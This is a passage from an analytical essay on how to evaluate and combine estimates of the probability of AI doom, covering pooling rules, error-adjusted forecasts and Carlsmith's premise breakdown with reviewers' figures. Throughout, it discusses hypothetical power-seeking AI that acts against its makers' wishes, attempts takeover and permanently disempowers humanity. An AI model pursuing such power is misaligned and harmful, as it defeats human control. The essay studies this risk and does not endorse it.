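An outsider who hears 99% from one person and 5% from another will probably take the average, which is 52%. Forecasters often use another rule, the geometric mean of the odds: multiply the two odds and take the square root. The odds are 99 and 1/19, so

√(99 × 1/19) ≈ 2.28,

which is a probability of about 70%. The outsider knows nothing more about AI at 70% than she did at 52%.

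The two rules differ more as the estimates get more extreme. If the first person says 99.99% instead of 99%, the average goes up by half a point, but the geometric mean of the odds goes up to 96%. One person can therefore move the pooled estimate a lot just by adding nines. Very low estimates can pull it down in the same way. If LeCun's estimate is 0.01%, averaging it with Soares's 95% gives about 48%, whereas the geometric mean of their odds gives 4%. Andreessen's zero brings the geometric mean down to zero, whatever anyone else says.

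Averaging makes sense if you think one of the two people is right and have no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds has the advantage of giving the same answer whether people pool their estimates before or after they hear some news. Suppose both people learn something that is four times as probable if doom is coming, which raises their estimates from 99% to 99.7% and from 5% to 17%. The geometric mean gives 90% in either order. With averaging, they get 81% if they pool first, but 59% if they update first. Someone who averages can fix this by also shifting weight towards whoever thought the news was more likely, but hardly anyone who quotes an average does so.

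A survey's summary figure also depends on how the answers are combined. The December 2024 researchers' mean answer was 18%, and their median was 10%. If we use Hanania's three quartiles as a rough substitute for the full set of answers, the average is 12% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 7%. The geometric mean is lower than the average here because the researchers' most extreme answers are mostly low, whereas it was higher in the first example because the 99% was the more extreme of the two estimates.

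Both rules assume that everyone is working from much the same evidence. Suppose instead that two people start at 50%, and each gets to 80% on evidence the other hasn't seen. An outsider who trusts both should multiply their likelihood ratios, 4 × 4, and end up at 94%, which is higher than either estimate. Few estimates of doom are independent in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares have worked together for years and wrote their book together, so Soares's agreement with Yudkowsky gives an outsider very little extra evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) is an extreme case. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey question. Their typical answer matches the researchers' latest median, but the models learned from text in which people discuss such numbers, so they hardly count as 241 more opinions.

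### Failed predictions of doom

People have long predicted the end of the world. The American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of followers that Christ would return in 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Yudkowsky's own nanotechnology prediction is another example. Every prediction of human extinction whose deadline has passed was wrong, which can make the next one seem likely to be wrong too.

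The earlier objection to scoring such forecasts also applies to this record. Survivors can only ever find failed forecasts, whether the forecasters were fools or were excellent and have been lucky to be wrong so far. On this reasoning, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of how good the forecasters were.

Not everyone accepts this. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He can't observe his own death, but he would still be foolish to dismiss the misses for that reason. He should suspect that the marksmen never meant to hit him. Likewise, if ten past predictions of extinction had each really had a 50% chance of coming true, humanity would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving them all. Its survival seems to be some evidence that the dangers were smaller. Philosophers still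 disagree about which argument is right.

A critic doesn't have to settle this, because many predictions of disaster leave people alive to check them. Ehrlich's did, and it failed. But some warnings of survivable disasters were right, such as epidemiologists' warnings over many years that a serious pandemic was coming. The failure rate therefore depends on whom the critic compares Soares with. It is close to 100% for preachers and much lower for epidemiologists. To choose between these comparisons, she has to look at his reasons, which the outside view was supposed to avoid.

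The history does show that an announcement of doom proves little by itself. Somebody is always making one, in safe decades and dangerous ones alike, so a new one should barely change anyone's estimate. It is much rarer for half the researchers in the relevant field, few of whom belong to any movement, to put the chance at 10% or more. Miller had no comparable support. The researchers' estimates are a good reason to treat AI as dangerous, but they don't support 90%, since nearly all of those researchers give a lower number.

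### Deference and the ad hominem objection

Harms complains that this line of criticism is ad hominem. Whether that matters depends on what the critic wants to conclude. It is a fallacy to argue that superintelligence won't kill us because Yudkowsky was wrong about nanotechnology. It is not a fallacy to cite the same mistake as a reason not to believe the 99.5% figure just because he says so, since his word is then the only evidence and its reliability matters. Garfinkel makes only the second kind of claim. He adds that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him and has gone to great lengths to explain his reasons.

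Ideally, a reader who has worked through those reasons could ignore the record, but Harms's defence of Yudkowsky and Soares relies on their years of failed attempts at alignment, which the reader hasn't shared. If the case for 95% depends partly on trusting that they searched hard and judged well when they found every approach hopeless, it is partly testimony. A record of overestimating their own insights, which Garfinkel alleges about the Flare years, bears directly on how far to trust that testimony. Harms can't reasonably ask critics to ignore that record while asking readers to trust Yudkowsky and Soares's experience.

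How much to trust them is harder to say. Ngo doesn't think anyone should simply adopt Yudkowsky's probabilities. He would correct them for overconfidence and then give the corrected worldview a good deal of weight, because he thinks few people have a coherent worldview on this subject. He thinks the exact number matters little, since being wrong by a factor of two seldom changes which projects deserve money. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with him in the same thread. If doom from AI is 99.99% certain, then preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity matters in only one future out of 10,000, since AI destroys humanity in the rest anyway. If the probability of doom is 50%, it matters in half of them. A funder who takes the first number literally would abandon nearly everything else. Shah's argument is stronger, at least for estimates as extreme as 99.99%.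 He also thinks many of Yudkowsky's probabilities are far too high, but he says that if he had no expertise in AI and wanted to defer, he would be inclined to give Yudkowsky's uncorrected worldview significant weight.

The outsider can calculate how much she would have to trust a high estimate to end up near it. Suppose she knows only the researchers' median of 10% and Soares's 95%, and takes a weighted average of the two. To reach 90%, she has to give Soares 94% of the weight, or about 85% if she uses a weighted geometric mean of the odds instead. So few of his and Yudkowsky's predictions have been scored that their records come nowhere near justifying either weight. Likewise, to get from the researchers' 10% down to 1% by averaging in LeCun's 0.01%, she would have to give LeCun 90% of the weight, and he has no scored record on this question either.

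So she has a good reason not to adopt Soares's number, even if she can't fault any step of his reasoning. But if she also tells him that he is overconfident, he can ask her which of his premises is false. He can agree that most researchers give lower numbers and that Yudkowsky has been badly wrong before, because neither fact shows which premise is false.

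## Whether uncertainty about the future counts against a high estimate

One common objection is that the future of a technology like AI is too hard to predict for anyone to be nearly 100% confident about it, even if they can't find a mistake in Soares's argument. This objection doesn't require any of his premises to be false.

The economist Tyler Cowen gave a well-known version of this argument on his blog Marginal Revolution. Scott Alexander quotes it at length in his Astral Codex Ten reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Cowen says that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring. He also says gloomy forecasts in particular deserve distrust, because it is easier to describe destruction than to see how everything in a functioning future would fit together, so people who keep arguing about the future talk themselves into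 pessimism. He calls extinction by AI a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and thinks we should go ahead with AI.

Cowen's point is stronger as a criticism of high estimates than as a case for going ahead. Someone who puts doom at 95% leaves 5% for every other way things could go, including all the ways nobody has thought of. If long-range forecasts usually leave out what turns out to matter most, 5% seems too low. However, the futures nobody has thought of also include bad ones, which weakens the criticism.

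### Ignorance does not favour survival

Alexander calls Cowen's reasoning the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the mistake of concluding that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. No one could say what it would do, but that uncertainty wouldn't reassure people.

Alexander looks for a better argument behind Cowen's and doesn't find one. Cowen might mean that things hardly ever kill humanity, so we should stay at a very low base rate unless we have strong evidence. But there is no base rate for alien starships or for AI that surpasses humans, and the two rival base rates described earlier (harmless inventions and exterminated predecessors) show how easily people can find one to suit them. Cowen might instead mean that a danger nobody can prove should count as zero. Against this, Alexander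 recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, before anyone had studied whether it could.

Alexander says that total uncertainty about a statement means 50%, and that anyone with a different number needs a specific case for it. This is a good answer to anyone who goes from "nobody knows" to "probably fine", but it doesn't support an estimate of 95%, so Soares needs a specific case as much as Cowen does. Alexander's own estimate is 33%.

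Uncertainty can also weaken such a case, because unreliable arguments should be given likelihood ratios closer to 1. If that cuts the ratio from 361 to 19, the person who went from 5% to 95% ends at 50% instead. But someone who began at 80% still ends at about 99% with a ratio of 19. How much the unpredictability of the future counts against a high estimate therefore depends on where the person started.

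### Why stories cannot be counted

Soares and Yudkowsky answer a milder version of the objection in "Are you just pessimistic?", part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a reader who has heard the optimists' hopeful stories and their own frightening ones, and who settles on a medium probability because the future is hard to predict.

They give the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. One writer could fill a book with stories of how the whales dwindled to eight and changed colour, and another could fill a book with stories in which this doesn't happen. That doesn't make the chance about half, because the number of stories depends only on how inventive the writers are. The same reasoning applies to Cowen's remark that doom is easier to describe, which is a reason to ignore how many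 stories of doom there are but doesn't make doom less likely.

The whale prediction is absurd because it is so specific and nothing is pushing the world towards it. Soares and Yudkowsky think a good outcome from superintelligence is similarly narrow, since an AI could steer towards many different futures and most of them aren't good for people. But they accept that a narrow outcome can happen if the dominant forces steering the world are pushing towards it. Nobody is breeding purple whales, whereas AI companies are at least trying to build systems that do what people want. Soares and Yudkowsky think present methods give the companies very little control over the result. They may be right, but the whale example is no evidence for that claim. The example shows that a reader shouldn't settle on 50% just because both sides have stories, but it supports 95% only if she already agrees that survival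 is as narrow a target as eight purple whales.

### An even split depends on the list of outcomes

The pull towards 50% comes from an old rule called the principle of indifference, under which outcomes get equal probabilities if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The rule works for dice because the six faces are alike and everybody divides the outcomes in the same way, but nobody has a list of outcomes like that for the future of AI.

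Suppose we divide the possible futures by what people manage to do:

- nobody builds superintelligence;
- somebody builds it, and it has the aims its makers intended;
- it has other aims, but people notice in time and shut it down;
- it has other aims, and nobody stops it.

Only the last of these is doom, so an even split gives 25%.

We can also divide the same futures by whose aims end up steering the world. Human aims are one possibility, which covers all the futures above except the last. The others are aims that a superintelligence might have instead, such as making copies of itself, gathering energy, or carrying on some calculation forever. If we list eighteen of these and add an entry for "anything else", there are twenty possibilities in total. People keep control in only one, so splitting the probability evenly gives a 95% chance that they lose it. Dividing the futures differently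 has moved the estimate from Amodei's figure to Soares's, although we have learned nothing new about AI.

Listing more harmless outcomes lowers the estimate instead. In Alexander's starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, or they might want to buy uranium and leave. Ninety-nine such outcomes and one in which they kill everyone, weighted equally, put the risk at 1%. He objects that the items aren't equally specific. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story about an alien religion that requires them to hand out gingerbread cookies every 555 galactic years.

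The objection also counts against his own default of 50%, which he illustrates with the meaningless question "are bloxors greeblic?" *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, a podcast episode, calls that default "insane". The word is too strong, but the default is fragile. If we learn that everything is exactly one of greeblic, trovish or plimmy, we still know nothing about bloxors, but the three words can't each have a 50% chance of applying to them.

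A critic who tells Soares to move towards 50% because the future is uncertain has to defend 50%, just as Soares has to defend 95%. If the case for 95% is only that there are many more bad aims than good ones, it also depends on a list of possible aims, and its defenders have to show that the way companies train AI makes the aims on that list about equally likely.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

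Critics can make better use of uncertainty by asking how likely it is that the argument for doom contains a mistake. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, separates the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should hold after allowing for flaws in the argument. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Political scientists misunderstand elections, and programmers make fatal errors, far more often than once in a billion, so nobody should be that sure of the result. He also found a creationist who put the odds that God created the living cell at 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one. The arithmetic may well have been correct, but the creationist assumed that without a creator a cell could only come together by pure chance, and didn't allow for the possibility that this assumption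 was false.

A real election shows the problem at less absurd numbers. Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* explained, just before the 2016 presidential election, why its model gave Hillary Clinton a 98% to 99% chance of winning. A more conservative assumption lowered that to about 95%, and win probabilities above 90% are hard to estimate, according to the post. Another site, FiveThirtyEight, gave her 60% to 70%. If we take the middle of each range, her loss favours FiveThirtyEight's estimate over the consortium's by about 23 to 1, and over the more conservative 95% by 7 to 1. One election can't prove that a model was bad, but changing one assumption had already more than doubled the model's estimate of her chance of losing.

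Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this idea into a formula. Write D for doom and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(D) = P(D given A) × P(A) + P(D given not A) × P(not A).

P(D given A) is the probability of doom that the argument yields, P(A) is how much one trusts the argument, and P(D given not A) is the probability one would give to doom if the argument were flawed.

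Suppose an argument yields 98%, we trust it at 80%, and our fallback is 20%. Then

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.784 + 0.04 ≈ 0.82.

The estimate falls from 98% to 82% without anybody finding a flaw. We can also work backwards. With the same fallback, somebody who wants to hold 95% on the strength of an argument that yields 99% must trust it at

(0.95 − 0.20) / (0.99 − 0.20) ≈ 0.95,

so she can allow only about a one in twenty chance that it is unsound. At Yudkowsky's 99.5% the demand is much harder to meet. Even if his argument made doom completely certain, he could allow at most a 1 in 160 chance that it is flawed.

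To show how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat that as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also distinguish between errors in the calculation, the model and the background theory. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one kind of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity was heating it.

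One parallel to the case for doom is a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State. The argument took about 30 steps to show that the machine wouldn't destroy the planet, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to a 0.3% chance that the argument is flawed. The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed a real gap. The argument relied on the Earth having survived similar collisions in nature, but, as with past predictions of doom, only survivors can look back at the record. The physicists were working with well-tested theories, and nobody has such a theory of superintelligence, so putting the chance of a flaw in an argument about it below 1 in 160 seems very bold. Putting that chance at 1 in 20 is bold too, but a critic would have to say more to rule it out.

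Defenders of a high estimate can reasonably answer that their number may already allow for error. If Soares thinks the argument itself yields 99% and says "at least 95%" because he might be wrong, then a critic who applies the formula to his 95% is counting the same doubt twice. The critic has to find out whether the number already includes that doubt. Still, Soares can't claim to have covered every possible error. As Ord and colleagues point out, an argument can allow for mistakes in its parts, but it can't fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

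The other answer is to offer more than one argument. Suppose Soares had two independent arguments, either of which would justify an estimate of 98% if sound, and we gave each an 80% chance of being sound. The chance that both fail would be 4%. If our estimate in that case were 20%, the overall estimate would be 0.98 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.04, or about 95%. This is a legitimate way to reach a high estimate, but the arguments have to be independent. Two arguments that both assume training can't give an AI the intended aims will both fail if that assumption is false.

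### What to believe if the argument fails

The fallback is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and people who disagree about doom will disagree about it too. Even if Soares's argument is unsound, his conclusion could still be true, because AI might kill everyone for a reason he hasn't thought of or through a war people fight with it. Setting the fallback near zero because the argument failed would repeat the safe uncertainty fallacy.

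| Fallback | Estimate from a 98% argument trusted at 80% | Trust needed to hold 95% on a 99% argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 82% | 95% |
| 50% | 88% | 92% |
| 80% | 94% | 79% |

A defender who thinks superintelligence would very probably be deadly even if the details of the argument are wrong will be near the bottom of the table, where doubts about the argument hardly matter. A critic near the top will think nobody could trust any such argument enough to justify a high estimate. The two can agree completely about the quality of the argument and still give estimates 15 points apart.

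Alexander answers that if an argument is flawed, we should move back towards what we would have believed without it. For his two-candidate election, that is about 50%. For Bob's chance of winning a lottery with a billion players, it is one in a billion, because even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, we have no reason to think it is fixed in Bob's favour. Doubts about an argument should therefore move us towards the prior, which isn't always near 50%. Soares and his critics already disagree about what the prior should be.

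The correction also raises very low estimates. If an argument yields LeCun's 0.01% and is trusted at 80%, with a fallback of 20%, the corrected estimate is 4%, which is 400 times as high. To stay at 0.01% with that fallback, LeCun would have to put the chance of a flaw in his argument below 1 in 2,000, even if the argument made doom impossible. Even with a much lower fallback of 1%, he could allow only a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw. Bentham's Bulldog, at 2.6%, could allow a 13% chance of a flaw with a fallback of 20%, which is more than Soares can allow at 95%. Andreessen, at zero, could allow no chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report calls a catastrophe impossible, it is impossible only if the report's argument is sound.

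### Whether any method justifies a number

No model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so neither the trust nor the fallback comes from a model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology. Their main claim, which is much broader, is that nobody has a method that justifies any particular P(doom), high or low. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026 with a new preface, which calls the latest estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024.

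Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is induction, which bases an estimate on past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers, and although the estimate might shift by 20% with a different set of drivers, that is accurate enough for insurance. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as the past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things we need to know.

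Deductive estimates come from a theory of how the thing being predicted works. For example, astronomers know how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls as the size of the asteroid rises, so they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the huge ones nobody has seen. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will respond to it.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament described earlier, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill in other areas carries over to AI, and they argue that even a good track record can't show whom to trust about very rare events, because it can't reveal errors about them. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who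 does the same except that she never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts before the first was 95% likely to have the better score. By symmetry, the same is true of someone who never goes above 99%. The problem matters less for the choice between 95% and 80%, because, as we saw, a few dozen forecasts at 95% are usually enough to tell the two apart.

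Narayanan and Kapoor say that the evidence doesn't support any number well enough to justify policy. That objection applies equally to 95%, 5% and 0.01%. A critic who says 95% is too high is making a different claim, that the evidence supports some lower number.

They don't always keep to this. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as people announcing a high P(doom) to show their commitment to the cause, but leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate it. They justify this by saying that people use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those people. That is reasonable as a rule about government, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that it is hard to see how they can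 be confident about what would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it.

### Deciding without a precise number

Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events. They largely agree with Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten), which defends doing so for events like people landing on Mars before 2050. The dispute is over whether governments should act on such rough numbers.

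The usual reply is that forecasters have no choice but to estimate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. The probabilities risk managers need are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to derive them from qualitative judgments. Doing nothing is also a choice, so people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to decide how to respond to it.

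Suppose a restriction on AI would halve the chance of doom but do one hundredth as much harm as doom itself. It is worth having if the chance of doom is above 2%, because halving a 2% chance lowers it by one percentage point, which is just enough to offset the harm. A government that rejects the restriction is acting as if the chance were lower than that, or as if the restriction worked less well or did more harm, even if no one has written down a number.

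But this reply only shows that the government needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2%. It doesn't need to choose between 20% and 95%, so the need to decide is no argument for a high estimate. Soares and Yudkowsky themselves say that even a fifty-fifty chance would be far more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. The exact number matters more when the alternatives are nearly as important, as in Shah's example of a funder choosing between AI and pandemics.

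*Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends making decisions without probabilities, by proposing courses of action, inviting others to criticise them, and choosing the one that best survives. This is a good way to find flaws in a plan. But one obvious criticism of an expensive restriction is that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and that criticism is hard to assess without some idea of how likely the danger is.

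Giving a range is a more promising compromise. If somebody can say only that doom is between 10% and 90% likely, the restriction in the example is justified at every number in that range. If her range is 0.1% to 30%, it doesn't settle whether the restriction is justified, and she knows that better information about the risk would be valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter asked whether the policies should also help if the risk is high, and they should if the range includes high numbers.

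Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a more formal version. He imagines a die with three faces you have seen, one with a star and two blank, and three you haven't seen. One of the six faces is known to have a star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Only two faces are known not to have stars, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three seen faces has a star, but that number doesn't show how much of the die is unseen.

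To apply this to doom, an expert would divide 100% into certainty of doom, certainty of survival, and ignorance. Lohn gets a single probability by dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two. Someone who is 95% certain of doom, 5% certain of survival and not ignorant has a probability of 95%. So does someone who is 19% certain of doom, 1% certain of survival and 80% ignorant. A critic who complains that nobody could know enough to be 95% certain has a strong case against the first person, but the second person agrees with that complaint. To lower her probability, the critic has to offer evidence for survival, of which she has almost none.

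Her 95% looks less impressive given how little evidence supports it. Lohn's formula also partly hides a choice of prior. As he notes, it in effect treats ignorance as a 50% prior, so the problem of how to divide the outcomes returns. He also admits that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable, and that different rules for combining their answers can give strange and conflicting results.

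A range can also mislead if people ignore its extremes. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates presents a spread of possible risks instead of one number, and argues that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk of an AI catastrophe is below 3%. He warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty is this wide. For a single decision, though, the mean is usually what matters. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 80%, the risk is probably below 3%, but a government that accepted it would be accepting the average, an 8.9% chance of doom.

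Replacing an estimate of 95% with a range of 60% to 99% makes it easier to see which decisions depend on the exact figure. The forecaster still has to explain why the range stops at 60%, and a critic can dispute that lower limit only by examining the argument for it.

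## Writing the estimate out as steps

To dispute an estimate of 95% in detail, a critic needs to see the argument behind it, usually as a list of steps with a probability for each. Two people who give 95% and 5% can then find the step they disagree on. But how they divide the argument into steps also affects the final estimate, and people on each side of this debate accuse the other side of getting its numbers from the way it chose the steps.

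### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known list comes from Joe Carlsmith, who was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers the danger that people lose control of AI systems that seek power. He has in mind AI that beats the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, that makes plans, and that understands how power would help it carry them out. If we call this strategic AI, his premises for the period up to 2070 are roughly these:

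1. People become able to build strategic AI at an affordable cost.
2. They have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It is much harder to build strategic AI that won't seek power against its makers' wishes than to build strategic AI that will, but that looks good enough to use.
4. Some of the AI in use does seek power in this way, and causes more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
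6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it ruins humanity's long-term prospects.

Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so he can multiply them. He gives the first premise 65%. He gives the second 80% rather than more, because simpler or more specialised systems might do most of the work people want from AI. He gives the third only 40%, because although he expects it to be very hard to give an AI exactly the right aims, people may only need it to behave well in the situations it actually meets, and testing should expose many problems.

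He gives 65% to the fourth premise, since smaller accidents may frighten people into acting first. He gives 40% to the fifth, since a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina did, falls far short of humans losing control. He gives 95% to the sixth, though he says he hasn't thought about it much.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He doesn't claim much precision for these estimates. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The questionnaire he gave his reviewers, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked them for "just a loose sense" of how likely each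 claim was.

### Where the reviewers part

Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The forecasting company Good Judgment also had a group of superforecasters assess the premises, and their final figures date from May 2023. The table shows the superforecasters' medians and Carlsmith's original figures alongside those of three reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Wallace, and one anonymous reviewer.

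| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic AI is feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 3. Safe version much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
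| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | none given | 70% |
| Product of the premises | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 2% | 2% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both end at 2%, but writing out their steps shows that they agree about very little. Wallace doubts that anyone will build strategic AI by 2070. The anonymous reviewer is nearly sure that people will be able to, but trusts them to learn from early accidents before anything costs a trillion dollars. If strategic AI became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's other figures would put his estimate at about 17%, while the anonymous reviewer's would give about 2.5%.

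The superforecasters' estimates imply a 42% chance that Carlsmith's first three premises all come true, twice the 21% that his own estimates imply. If all three do come true, he sees a 25% chance of catastrophe and they see 0.5%. They think people will contain the damage, so a critic who cites their 1% as a sign that strategic AI is far off, or easy to make safe, has misread them.

Part of this gap comes from the superforecasters giving only a 40% chance that losing power would be a catastrophe, which is largely a question of values rather than forecasting. Permanent disempowerment counts as doom here, so it is fairer to compare the estimates through the fifth premise, which are 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

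The lowest estimate, 0.00002%, is so low mainly because the reviewer gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. The other four premises multiply to about 4%, so the figures for the third and fifth most need defending.

### What survival requires

Soares also reviewed the argument, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He starts from a shorter version with three premises: strategic AI is feasible, the safe kind is much harder to build, and the unsafe kind then brings about a catastrophe. Carlsmith had given these 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. They differ most on the last premise, where Soares's figure is nearly five times Carlsmith's.

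Most of the chance of survival that Soares allows here comes from the possibility that AI takes longer than he expects. If strategic AI becomes feasible by 2070, his other two figures give a P(doom) of 90%, so his estimate is high only when it is conditional on AI arriving by then.

His larger complaint is that Carlsmith made catastrophe the outcome that needs every step. Such an argument is conjunctive, whereas an argument is disjunctive if any one of its steps is enough. Elsewhere Soares sets out his own model the other way round, with survival as the outcome that needs everything to go right. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, and his requirements for avoiding it fall into three groups:

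- **The state of the world.** Some plan for using powerful AI to head off the danger has to exist, a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments must not wreck it.
- **The technical work.** Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and have to do much of the work before they have the dangerous kind of AI to study.
- **The organisations.** The team that gets there first has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology away from less careful rivals.

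If we treat each group as a single requirement, give each a 50% chance of being met and assume they are independent, the chance that all three are met is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The chance of doom is then 87.5%, even though we assumed that no single requirement was more likely to fail than to be met.

They aren't independent, of course. A world that handles one of these problems well will probably handle the others well too. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity turns out to be competent about AI, and that each requirement has a 90% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is now

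0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.365,

and doom falls from 87.5% to about 63%.

Soares accepts this. He writes that listing more problems cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. His high estimate therefore depends much less on the number of problems he lists than on his expectation that people will deal with AI badly, for which he cites the American government's response to COVID as evidence.

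One reader pointed out that the list omits the premise that a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, which Soares seems to treat as nearly certain. If such an AI had an 80% chance of winning, the 87.5% in the simple version would fall to 70%. Another reader complained that Soares mostly says what he thinks has to happen without arguing for it.

The forecaster Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, gives a good reason for taking the survival version seriously anyway. Listing steps to doom leads people to picture one AI system and ask whether it would take over. But to be safe, the world has to reach a state in which no developer releases a system that would take over, and that is harder the more developers there are. Lifland's own figures for the six premises multiply to 30%. Carlsmith replied that asking whether the world reaches a good state brings in too much, including misuse of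 AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

Bentham's Bulldog argues from a list of five things that could each prevent doom. Nobody may build superintelligent agents (10%). If somebody does, ordinary training may be enough to align them (70%). If it isn't, better methods may work (70%). If those fail as well, AI systems may try something terrible before they are strong enough to succeed, and people may then shut them down (60%). Finally, superintelligence may be unable to defeat humanity (20%). Doom has to get past all five:

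0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

He adds that even if each stage had a 90% chance of going wrong, the total would be only 59%.

This calculation covers only misaligned AI. The Bulldog gives about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. By the definition used here, his P(doom) is therefore roughly 10%, four times the figure usually quoted. Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, points out that the book's title could come true this way too, since everyone could die whether the AI was misaligned or obeying somebody. He also thinks the stages don't take enough account of gradual disempowerment, or of one rogue AI among many well-behaved ones holding humanity hostage.

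The Bulldog says that his 70% chance for better alignment methods already assumes that ordinary training has failed. But that failure would be evidence that alignment is hard. If it lowered the chance for better methods from 70% to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. If developers who had failed twice were also less likely to notice the danger and shut the systems down, with a 30% chance instead of 60%, the total would reach 9%. These figures are only illustrations, but they show that modest links between the stages can more than triple the estimate.

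To put P(doom) above 72%, someone would have to give the first or last stage a higher probability than the Bulldog does, because those two figures allow at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even if the three stages in between are certain.

### How the form pushes the result

A chain of five required steps gives 95% overall only if each step has a probability of about 99%. With six steps, as in Carlsmith's argument, 90% overall requires about 98% for each. Few people feel comfortable giving such high probabilities, so their overall estimates come out low. When the steps are required for survival instead of doom, the same discomfort raises the estimated chance of doom.

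| Number of steps | Doom needs all, 50% each | Survival needs all, 50% each | Doom needs all, 80% each | Survival needs all, 80% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 51% | 49% |
| 5 | 3% | 97% | 33% | 67% |
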